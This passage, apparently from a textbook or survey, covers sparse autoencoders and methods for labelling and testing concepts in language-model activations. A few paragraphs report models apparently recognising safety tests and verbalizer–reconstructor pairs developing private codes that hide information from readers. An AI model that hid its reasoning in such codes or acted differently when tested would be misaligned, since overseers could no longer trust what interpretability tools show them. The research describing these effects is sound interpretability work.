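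A shorter list of active concepts is easier to read but leaves out more of the activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using dictionaries of 16,384 concepts. With TopK, explained variance rose from 86.2% at 32 active concepts per token to 90.2% at 80, where 100% is perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation.

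Explained variance can miss errors that affect the model's predictions. A more direct test is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used both measures on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Raising the target from 80 to 160 active concepts made little difference to explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. The additional concepts apparently captured small parts of the activation that later layers depend on.

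Making the dictionary larger does not always improve it. He and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 concepts with the same sparsity. On attention-layer outputs, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently from layer to layer. He and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionaries split broad concepts into less consistent pieces.

Training SAEs for every layer is expensive, so many researchers rely on open suites. Google's Gemma Scope covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and selected layers of the largest. Newer suites include Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. The suite from He and colleagues covers three positions in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but only one position in the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B. Anyone who uses a suite inherits its sparsity and dictionary size, along with less obvious choices such as the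 random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to Google's researchers, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similar concepts in neighbouring layers may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, a general concept may split into more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting ("feature" is the usual word for an SAE's concept). *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics concept that splits into algebra, geometry and others. Each piece is readable, but none corresponds to mathematics as a whole, and the pieces take up space in the dictionary.

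Feature absorption is harder to notice. A concept appears to mean "starts with S", but it stays inactive on "short" and "small" because more specific concepts activate on those words instead. This could mislead an auditor who uses a "medicine" concept to find every text in which a classifier represents medicine. If a "surgery" concept activates in its place on some texts, the auditor will miss them. Removing the "medicine" concept would also leave the medical information in the classifier's representation of those texts intact.

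Both problems follow from rewarding sparsity one activation at a time. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of a general concept and 4 units of a specific one, in perpendicular directions. Keeping them separate takes two active concepts, and the codes sum to 7. The activation has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a single direction that combines the concepts in the same proportion reconstructs it with one active concept and a code of 5. The penalty and the TopK limit both favour the combined direction. Jin and colleagues prove that this holds in general, assuming that reconstruction is equally good either way. But a single combined direction is exact only if the two concepts always occur in the same proportion.

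Their remedy is a penalty calculated over a batch of texts. For each concept whose direction is similar to another's, it takes the square root of the sum of that concept's squared codes across the batch, then adds these values together. Suppose 24 texts contain only the general concept, with a code of 3, and one text contains both concepts, as above. Keeping the concepts separate gives a penalty of √(25 × 3²) + 4 = 19, while absorption gives a higher one, √(24 × 3²) + 5 ≈ 19.7. Under the ordinary penalty, absorption would still score lower, at 77 compared with 79.

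The remedy depends on the general concept being common enough relative to the specific one. In an SAE with 65,536 concepts, Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 pairs affected by absorption and found that 88.1% met the condition for their guarantee. They report that the remedy reduced splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. More training data seems to be no substitute, since Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that it did not consistently reduce absorption.

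### Why retraining produces different concepts

An SAE starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different concepts. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small research model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the concepts of one SAE with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A concept counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). By this measure, 42% of the concepts were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 concepts on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared.

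Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima where training can settle. The overlap between SAEs fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's concepts had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched concepts are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately when it would be active. A single SAE therefore misses some readable concepts. However, accurate descriptions are only weak evidence for a concept, because SAEs trained on models with random weights can yield them too.

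Gerasimov and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting values. For each concept in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a concept stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table shows the results for several types of SAE, each with 16,384 concepts, on the same layer of GPT-2.

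| SAE type | Active concepts per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

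The older ReLU design is much more reproducible than TopK but reconstructs activations less well. JumpReLU matches TopK's best reconstruction with about a third as many unstable concepts, but it uses more active concepts. Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. In the TopK setting with 64 active concepts, the share of unstable concepts levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

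Unstable concepts contribute relatively little to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing groups of concepts. They removed four times as many unstable concepts as stable ones, to allow for the unstable ones being active less often, but removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect. Unstable concepts also tended to concern surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable concepts.

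Different runs often seem to describe the same region of activation space with different axes, much as NMF and SVD did with the restaurant reviews. The directions of unstable concepts varied between runs, but they spanned similar subspaces. To test whether crowding concepts into a small subspace could make them unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial activations from 100 known concepts, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Crowding is therefore enough to cause instability, though the instability of real SAEs may have other causes as well.

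One practical response is to train several SAEs and keep the concepts that recur across them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled concepts from different runs, selected the most reproducible ones and briefly trained a new SAE from them. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

Good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether training has settled on particular concepts. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference's by 25 million tokens. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, the SAE shared only 16.9% of its concepts with the reference at that point, compared with 2.2% at 5 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million.

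### When the concepts are unique

Theorists call concepts identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the concepts. The NMF concepts in the restaurant example are identifiable because one review lies on each axis, and the only non-negative directions that can produce both reviews are the axes. If the reviews had instead been (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), NMF could have used either the axes or the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). To identify the concepts, NMF needs some texts that contain each concept without the other.

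The SVD concepts are also unique, apart from their signs, because the two directions account for different amounts of the data. Two methods can therefore each have a unique solution and still produce different concepts. Identifiability rules out arbitrary variation between runs, but it does not show that a method's assumptions suit the model or that people will understand the concepts.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general way to prove that concepts are unique. They treat concepts as hidden quantities that generate the activations. If two sets of concepts explain the same activations, some transformation must turn one set of codes into the other. Assumptions about how concepts occur and how they combine each rule out some transformations. If only reordering and rescaling remain, the concepts are unique.

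This approach recovers two classic results. One is that, when at most s concepts are active at a time, the concepts are unique up to order and scale if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The condition involves 2s directions because, if two different sparse codes gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2s non-zero entries. The corresponding directions, weighted by those entries, would then sum to zero, which linear independence rules out.

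With 64 active concepts, every set of 128 directions would have to be independent. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce this, and Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual class of SAEs lacks the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that reconstruction is exact and that any combination of up to s concepts can occur. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for an unknown number of concepts, but it also requires conditions such as nearly perpendicular directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore treats sparse, accurate reconstruction as insufficient evidence that an SAE has identified the underlying concepts.

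The other result is that ICA's concepts are unique, up to order and sign once their scale is fixed, if they are independent, combine linearly without losing information and include at most one with a normal distribution. Two or more normally distributed concepts on the same scale would form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation, so the data would not determine a unique set of axes. Independence is a strong assumption for text, where "surgery" and "hospital" tend to occur together.

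Rocchi and colleagues' framework compares two dictionaries but does not address whether either is unique. When codes cannot be negative, a dictionary can produce only the activations inside a cone, the region reached by adding the dictionary's directions in non-negative amounts. A dictionary can therefore express a concept from another dictionary exactly when the concept's direction lies inside its own cone. In the restaurant example, the NMF dictionary's cone is the quadrant where both numbers are non-negative. This quadrant excludes (1, −1)/√2, SVD's contrast between food and service, so NMF's concepts cannot express that contrast without subtraction.

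Nelson and colleagues prove that a fixed dictionary may still leave the codes undetermined. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (1, 1) can then be written as one unit each of the first two concepts or as √2 units of the third. Two SAEs could therefore learn this same dictionary and still give a reader different explanations of the same text. Nelson and colleagues also show that the codes become nearly unique if reconstruction is good, the concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and the directions that the SAE uses on real data are close enough to perpendicular. The perpendicularity condition is easier to check than the classical one, which covers every possible combination. For two SAEs to agree, training must also find the best solution, which Ghosh and colleagues treat as a separate condition.

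Some changes that make concepts more reproducible may make them harder to read. Nelson and colleagues point out that SAE dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions because the codes cannot be negative. Their version allows negative codes, so one direction can replace such a pair. It reconstructs activations better and is more stable than a standard TopK SAE. However, a concept can then stand for one idea when its code is positive and another when it is negative, as the second SVD concept did with food and service.

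## Turning a concept into something a person can read

Extraction produces directions or clusters of vectors in activation space, and people can't read either without a label. The table shows six kinds of label for a concept that is active in biographies of surgeons.

| Kind of label | What the reader sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Most-activating words | surgery, scalpel, operation | The words appear without their context |
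| Word cloud | The same words, with frequent ones larger | Common words can crowd out more distinctive ones |
| Highlighted passages | Several biographies with phrases such as "heart surgeries" marked | The reader has to work out what the passages have in common |
| Human label | "Surgical procedures" | Annotators need time and may choose different names |
| Concept-bank label | "Surgery", the best match in a fixed list | The list may not contain the right idea |
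| LLM-written description | "Mentions of surgeons performing operations" | A fluent description may be wrong or too general |

Word lists, word clouds and passages show readers the evidence and let them interpret it. Names and descriptions are quicker to read, but they replace the evidence with someone else's interpretation.

To use a concept bank, a researcher picks the entry whose examples overlap most with the texts where the concept is active. Sajjad and colleagues matched clusters to linguistic categories in a similar way. Researchers need experiments to tell whether a bank's names help readers more than raw word lists do.

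LLM-written descriptions have become the usual choice for large dictionaries because nobody can label 100,000 concepts by hand. But Feldhus and Kopf warn that these descriptions depend heavily on the prompt and on which LLM writes them.

### Describing, predicting and scoring

The standard procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, but it works for any concept that has one activation value per token:

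1. **Describe.** Find the passages in which the concept is most active, show them to an LLM along with the activation of each token, and ask for a short description.
2. **Predict.** Give an LLM, called the simulator, only the description and a text. It predicts the concept's activation at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

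Suppose a concept's activations on the six words of "The surgeon picked up the scalpel" are 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and 6. A simulator given the description "surgery" might predict 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activations. A simulator given "surgeons" might predict 10 for the second word and 0 for the rest, and the correlation would still be 0.80. A description can therefore score fairly well even if it leaves out part of what activates the concept.

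Few of the descriptions scored even that well. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, also reports that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them.

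Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the numerical prediction with an easier question. In their detection test, an LLM reads a description and a text and decides whether the concept is active in that text. The score depends on how often the LLM is right. In a related test, called fuzzing, the LLM decides whether the words marked in a text are the ones that activate the concept.

Yes-or-no answers are easier to collect for large numbers of concepts, but they don't measure how strongly a concept is active. The score also depends on which texts the test includes where the concept is inactive. If those texts are all about football and cooking, the description "medicine" will score as well as "surgery" for a concept that responds only to surgery. Both kinds of scoring rely on a second opaque model, and Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at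 finding patterns.

### How a label can mislead

A description based on the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. For example, a concept might have an activation of 9 on "scalpel" and 2 on "knife" in recipes. An LLM that is given only the top passages would describe surgical instruments, and a reader wouldn't know that the concept is also active in recipes. A high score doesn't rule this out because, according to OpenAI, a score of 0.8 means the description covers most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour.

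The label may also cover only one of several meanings, as "food" does for the direction that contrasted food with service. Some concepts have no short description because they respond to many unrelated things or because people have no word for what they represent.

Even a complete account of what activates a concept leaves out the concept's effect on the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The label "full stops" would be correct whether the neuron makes the model begin the next word with a capital letter or helps it count sentences.

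*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the neuron descriptions by Bills and colleagues in two ways. The observational test checks whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. The intervention test checks whether the concept influences the model's behaviour through that neuron. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and their neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second.

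### Describing what goes in and what comes out

One remedy is to describe a concept's triggers and effects separately. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built DAFI, an agent that writes three descriptions of each SAE concept: what activates it, what it promotes in the output, and how the two are related. In their running example, a concept is active on "cat" and "kitten" but makes the model more likely to produce "cute" and "lovely", so neither "cats" nor "affection" would be a complete label.

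DAFI scores the three descriptions separately:

- **Input score.** An LLM writes texts that fit the description and closely related texts that fall just outside it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting texts that activate the concept and the share of outside texts that do not. A description that is too broad does badly on the fitting texts, and one that is too narrow does badly on the outside texts.
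- **Output score.** DAFI amplifies the concept and records how the model's score for each possible next token changes. Suppose "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "whiskers" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same increases but wrongly includes "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.
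- **Functional score.** An LLM judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the stated connection.

If a description fails, the agent gathers more evidence and revises the description, for up to ten rounds. Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on concepts from Gemma-2-2B and compared it with SAGE, an agent that describes only inputs; Token Change, which describes only outputs; and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent.

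| Method | Concepts tested | Input score | Output score | Functional score | LLM tokens per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | – | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | – | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 0.76 million |

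The comparison favours DAFI somewhat, because it revises its descriptions to raise these same scores and keeps the best round. Before revision, its input score was 82.1%, only 3.8 points above SAGE's. Two researchers experienced with SAEs also rated the functional descriptions of 40 concepts without seeing the automatic scores. They agreed with the LLM judge on whether a description was good enough in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. Both were specialists, so the check does not show that other readers would understand the descriptions.

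DAFI's results show that a concept's input and output descriptions often differ. Liu and colleagues examined 215 concepts for which both descriptions had passed. In 29.3% of them, the two descriptions expressed the same idea, as with a concept that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7%, the ideas were different but related, as with a concept that responds to tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. In the remaining 7.0%, they found no established connection, as with a concept that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

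The exact proportions depend on how finely one divides ideas, since a reader might reasonably count tourism and its destinations as one topic. But someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know about "whilst", which a label based on inputs would not include.

### Reading the direction itself

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, try to avoid depending on example texts when they label a new concept. They add the concept's direction to the activations of an LLM while it reads a fixed request for an explanation, and train the LLM to answer with a label. At each of several positions in the request, an activation h becomes

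h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the original activations at those positions, and α sets the strength. Training changes only the layers after the point of injection.

The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE concepts with automatic descriptions. Meng and colleagues used an LLM to discard vague or poorly supported descriptions. They then tested the method on concepts left out of training, where an LLM, with no human raters, judged whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's.

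The best version used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with 48,000 training labels. Its labels agreed with the reference for 52.3% of 1,000 concepts that met the training standard and 56.1% of 1,000 that met a stricter one. Agreement reached 80.5% on 200 concepts from near the start of the dictionary, which the SAE's training prioritises. The same LLM without this training scored between 1.2% and 2.5%. Agreement was much lower in later layers, where the LLM has less computation left to interpret the direction. At layer 53, it was 24.5% on the stricter set with 24,000 training labels.

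These figures measure agreement with labels inferred from top-activating texts, so the method can reproduce errors in those labels. When it disagrees with a label, its description may be better. Neuronpedia describes one concept as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer calls it "forever", and the word that activates it most is always "forever". The method can also combine concepts. When Meng and colleagues injected directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, the method produced "love of coffee".

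### Describing an activation without a dictionary

The methods above label concepts one at a time, and a reader then has to combine the labels of whichever concepts are active. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go straight from an activation to a few paragraphs of text. Their method, from Anthropic, resembles an SAE with words in place of the codes:

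1. A verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives an activation and writes a description.
2. A reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one under study, reads only that description and produces a vector.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between this vector and the original activation.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. This objective does not require readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries of the text preceding each activation. A penalty for unusual output during the later training also helps keep the descriptions readable. Explained variance rises from 30–40% after the first stage to 60–80% at the end.

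Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data for a cause and found prompts translated into English whose responses were still in the original language.

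The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

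### Retrieval instead of training

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether methods that train on activations find anything that a search through stored examples would miss. Their agent, HARP, uses a database of about 26 million activations from 3,900 documents, each stored with the surrounding text. It never sees the text behind the activation it has to explain. It works as follows:

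1. Retrieve the stored activations most similar to the target and read their contexts.
2. Identify a shared theme, such as music, and average the activations that fit it to obtain a direction.
3. Remove that direction from the target and search again.
4. If the theme has disappeared from the results, accept the concept and look for the next one.

To test concept discovery, Balasubramanian and Feizi took 200 passages each from BILLS (summaries of US Congressional bills) and WIKI (short Wikipedia paragraphs). They averaged Gemma-2-9B's activations over each passage and used each method to find five concepts in the average. The SAE baseline used about 131,000 concepts from Gemma Scope. It ranked the active ones, giving less weight to those active everywhere, and an LLM then chose five based on their Neuronpedia labels. They also tested an activation oracle, which is an LLM trained to answer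 questions about activations.

An LLM judge scored coverage (how many of a passage's main concepts the five captured) and importance (how central each of the five was), once against the passage and once against concepts that people had written for it. HARP beat both alternatives on every measure and both datasets, with gains in coverage of 1.6 and 1.9 times. Among the oracle's later concepts, 24% on BILLS and 31% on WIKI duplicated earlier ones. The SAE's labels tended to be vague.

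The result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. HARP initially did badly on BILLS because its database contained few legal texts, and the researchers added some before the final test. They present this as an advantage of retrieval, since an SAE would need retraining, but it also means that only HARP was adapted to BILLS. The SAE pipeline also depended on existing labels, so good concepts could have scored badly because their labels were vague. Both scores compare the answers with the passage, so a method that finds similar texts can do well without revealing anything about how the model processes the passage.

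HARP must also return five concepts. It is instructed to keep its best attempt if a theme survives removal, so some accepted concepts may have failed the agent's own check.

### Checking the text against the activation

The simplest way to check a free-form description is to compare it with the input, which exposes invented details. This comparison cannot show whether the model has inferred something, such as that it is in a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this inference indirectly, by changing things that should affect whether the model recognises a test. Descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluation transcripts than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the test scenarios more realistic.

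Another check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and carrot in the description to a mouse and cheese, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that some of the description's content affects the output, but it does not verify every sentence in the description.

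Reconstruction provides a more general test, but only a weak one for individual claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a publicly released autoencoder of this kind for Qwen-2.5-7B. He changed one claim in a description at a time, for instance replacing one name with another, and measured how much the reconstruction score r fell:

grounding = r(original description) − r(edited description)

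The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The original descriptions averaged 0.84, but changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims tested. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, a good overall score is little evidence for any particular detail.

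More troublingly, the verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might always write "mirror" when the text mentions a lamp, and the reconstructor could learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes in the phrasing or word order, but it doesn't rule out codes like the one in the example, because a faithful paraphrase would keep the false mention of a mirror.

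Dingeto tested small models on artificial texts whose content he knew exactly. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false words affected the reconstruction. When he replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the false words lost most of their effect, while true claims kept theirs.

His proposed remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen information stays easy to read from its activations. The method, RECAP, attaches simple linear predictors to a layer and trains them together with the model:

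total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

The weight w controls how much the added goal counts. After training, a new linear classifier, called a probe, reads the same information from the activation to check what the verbalizer writes. Dingeto applied this method to Pythia-160M, with 64 words as the chosen information. The probe gave a true claim a higher score than a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. The effect on the model's ordinary predictions was too small to distinguish from zero.

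The verbalizer remained less reliable than the probe. With RECAP, 44% of the words it reported as being in the text were there, up from 6% without it. In a further test, Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with false ones, choosing the edits that best preserved the reconstruction score. The probe still separated true from false 95.2% of the time with RECAP, but it was no better than chance without it.

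RECAP covers only information chosen in advance, and it requires changing the model, so an auditor who receives a finished model cannot use RECAP. It also guarantees only that the information is present in the activation. Dingeto found that altering the activations that contained the information barely changed the model's behaviour.

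## Testing whether the model uses the concepts

Researchers use two kinds of test to check whether a model uses the concepts found in its activations. In a preservation test, they rebuild the activation from its concepts and check how much of its original behaviour the model keeps. In an intervention test, they change one concept and check how the output changes. A preservation test evaluates the whole set of concepts, called a dictionary, at once, so a dictionary can pass even if many of its concepts never affect an output.

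### Rebuilding the activation from its concepts

The simplest test of what a dictionary preserves is reconstruction error, but a dictionary can have a low error and still lose information that affects the output. Suppose an activation consists of two unrelated numbers, the first with a variance of 99 across texts and the second with a variance of 1, and the output depends only on the second. A dictionary that captures only the first number explains 99% of the variance but loses the only number that affects the output.

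Running the rest of the model on the rebuilt activation avoids this problem, but it requires a measure of how much the output changes. One such measure is KL divergence, which compares the new output probabilities q with the original ones p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two probability distributions are identical. If a classifier gives "surgeon" a probability of 0.9 and "nurse" 0.1, and reconstruction changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.053 bits.

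For classifiers, researchers also report completeness, the share of the model's accuracy that survives when predictions have to go through the concepts:

completeness = (accuracy through the concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

With ten equally common occupations, chance is 10%. If the classifier is right 90% of the time and its concept-based version 74%, completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. Even with a score of 1, the two versions could disagree on up to 20% of texts, because both could be right 90% of the time but wrong on different texts.

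### How a scoring rule can inflate faithfulness

Every preservation test needs a rule for computing an output from the concepts. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) calls this rule a surrogate and argues that some surrogates contribute so much to the output themselves that a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. The paper's evidence comes only from the final layer of vision models.

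A concept explanation usually consists of the active concepts and an importance score for each. The test for ICE, an image method based on NMF, rebuilds the whole activation and runs it through the original model without using the importance scores. The test for ConceptSHAP, another image method, trains a network with about a million parameters to turn concepts back into activations. A reader cannot do either calculation, so neither test measures what a reader can work out from the explanation.

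Kumar and Ahuja checked these tests on three explanations whose order from best to worst was known in advance. The first was perfect because it used the final layer's own weights as concepts and importances. The second kept the concepts but had random importances, and the third had random concepts and importances. The table shows how often the surrogate chose the same class as the model.

| Test | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
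|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ICE's test could not detect the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's gave its best score to the random explanation. SURF is Kumar and Ahuja's own measure. Its surrogate is a plain weighted sum:

score for a class = Σₖ (importance of concept k) × (amount of concept k)

The 97.5% also shows that agreement on the top class is a lenient measure. SURF adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities and halves the total, so 0 means the sets are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. By this measure, random importances raised the error from 0 to 0.862.

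Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on an image classifier, with five concepts per class. An SAE had the lowest error, 0.195. ICE matched the classifier's top class on 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628. CRAFT, which combines NMF with sensitivity analysis much as COCKATIEL does for text, had an error of 0.878.

Some of that error may come from using importance scores as weights, which not every method intends. A Sobol index, for example, is a share of variance and cannot be negative, so it cannot show that a concept counts against a class. The criticism still matters for usability because a reader who sees a list of importances may well treat them as weights. Text classifiers split at the penultimate layer often have a linear last step too, so researchers could apply the same check to them, though the image results do not indicate how text methods would score.

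### A certificate for SAE reconstructions

For language models, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the preservation test into a statistical guarantee. They replace one layer's activations with SAE reconstructions, measure the next-token loss on held-out text, and derive an upper limit on the original model's loss on new text from the same source:

model's loss ≤ loss through the SAE + reconstruction gap + Δ × mismatch

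The reconstruction gap is the average absolute difference between the two losses. Mismatch is the share of new texts that need concepts absent from an earlier calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full certificate adds terms that shrink as the sample grows. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that measuring the model's loss directly would give a tighter limit, but this would provide no information about the SAE.

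A certificate counts as informative if its limit is below the loss from treating every token as equally likely, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for some of that model's layers. Without an SAE, the model's loss was 5.29 bits.

| Layer | Loss through the SAE | KL divergence | Same top token | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 bits | 12.05 bits | 0.8% | 26.29 bits |
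| 16 | 10.72 bits | 5.93 bits | 18.1% | 17.05 bits |
| 20 | 8.73 bits | 3.87 bits | 36.2% | 12.52 bits |
| 24 | 7.90 bits | 2.96 bits | 46.6% | 10.72 bits |
| 30 | 6.21 bits | 1.11 bits | 67.0% | 7.17 bits |

The last column assumes unlimited evaluation data. At layer 30, for instance, the three terms sum to 6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 ≈ 7.17 bits. None of the tested layers from 4 to 16 can get a certificate with any amount of data. Reconstructions at early layers are less accurate, and the rest of the model then amplifies the errors, while errors introduced at layer 24 or later barely grow. The layers of GPT-2 Small differed much less, so this is not a general rule. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied the same TopK rule to every SAE, which may disadvantage SAEs trained with a different rule.

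The standard for a certificate is low. Layer 24 passes, although the model using the reconstruction chooses the original model's top token less than half the time. The certificate also covers average loss, which can hide failures on particular texts. On a short deduction puzzle about a violinist, the layer 24 reconstruction preserved the prediction almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.01 bits. On another, about whether an enzyme was insoluble, the divergence was 1.47 bits and the model no longer predicted the right word, even though one of the most active concepts was associated with "dissolve" and "soluble". Someone who saw that concept would probably assume the reconstruction had kept what the model needed.

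### Removing or adding one concept

Intervention tests deal with individual concepts. Li and colleagues define ablation as finding the activation closest to the original in which the concept's score is zero. If h is the activation and the score is v·h, the solution is to subtract the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

The other basic intervention is to add a small amount of the concept:

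h′ = h + εv

As ε shrinks, the change in output divided by ε approaches the gradient along v, which is the output's sensitivity to the concept.

Suppose a classifier's last activation is h = (3, 4) and its output weights are (0.1, 1). The weighted sum, or logit, is 0.1 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 4.3, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.987. The two concepts are the first coordinate, v = (1, 0), and the second, v = (0, 1).

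| Intervention | Activation | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 4.3 | 0.987 |
| Remove the first concept | (0, 4) | 4.0 | 0.982 |
| Remove the second concept | (3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.574 |

If the first concept is clearly labelled "university" and the second has a confusing list of top words, someone choosing by readability would keep the first, even though the model hardly uses it.

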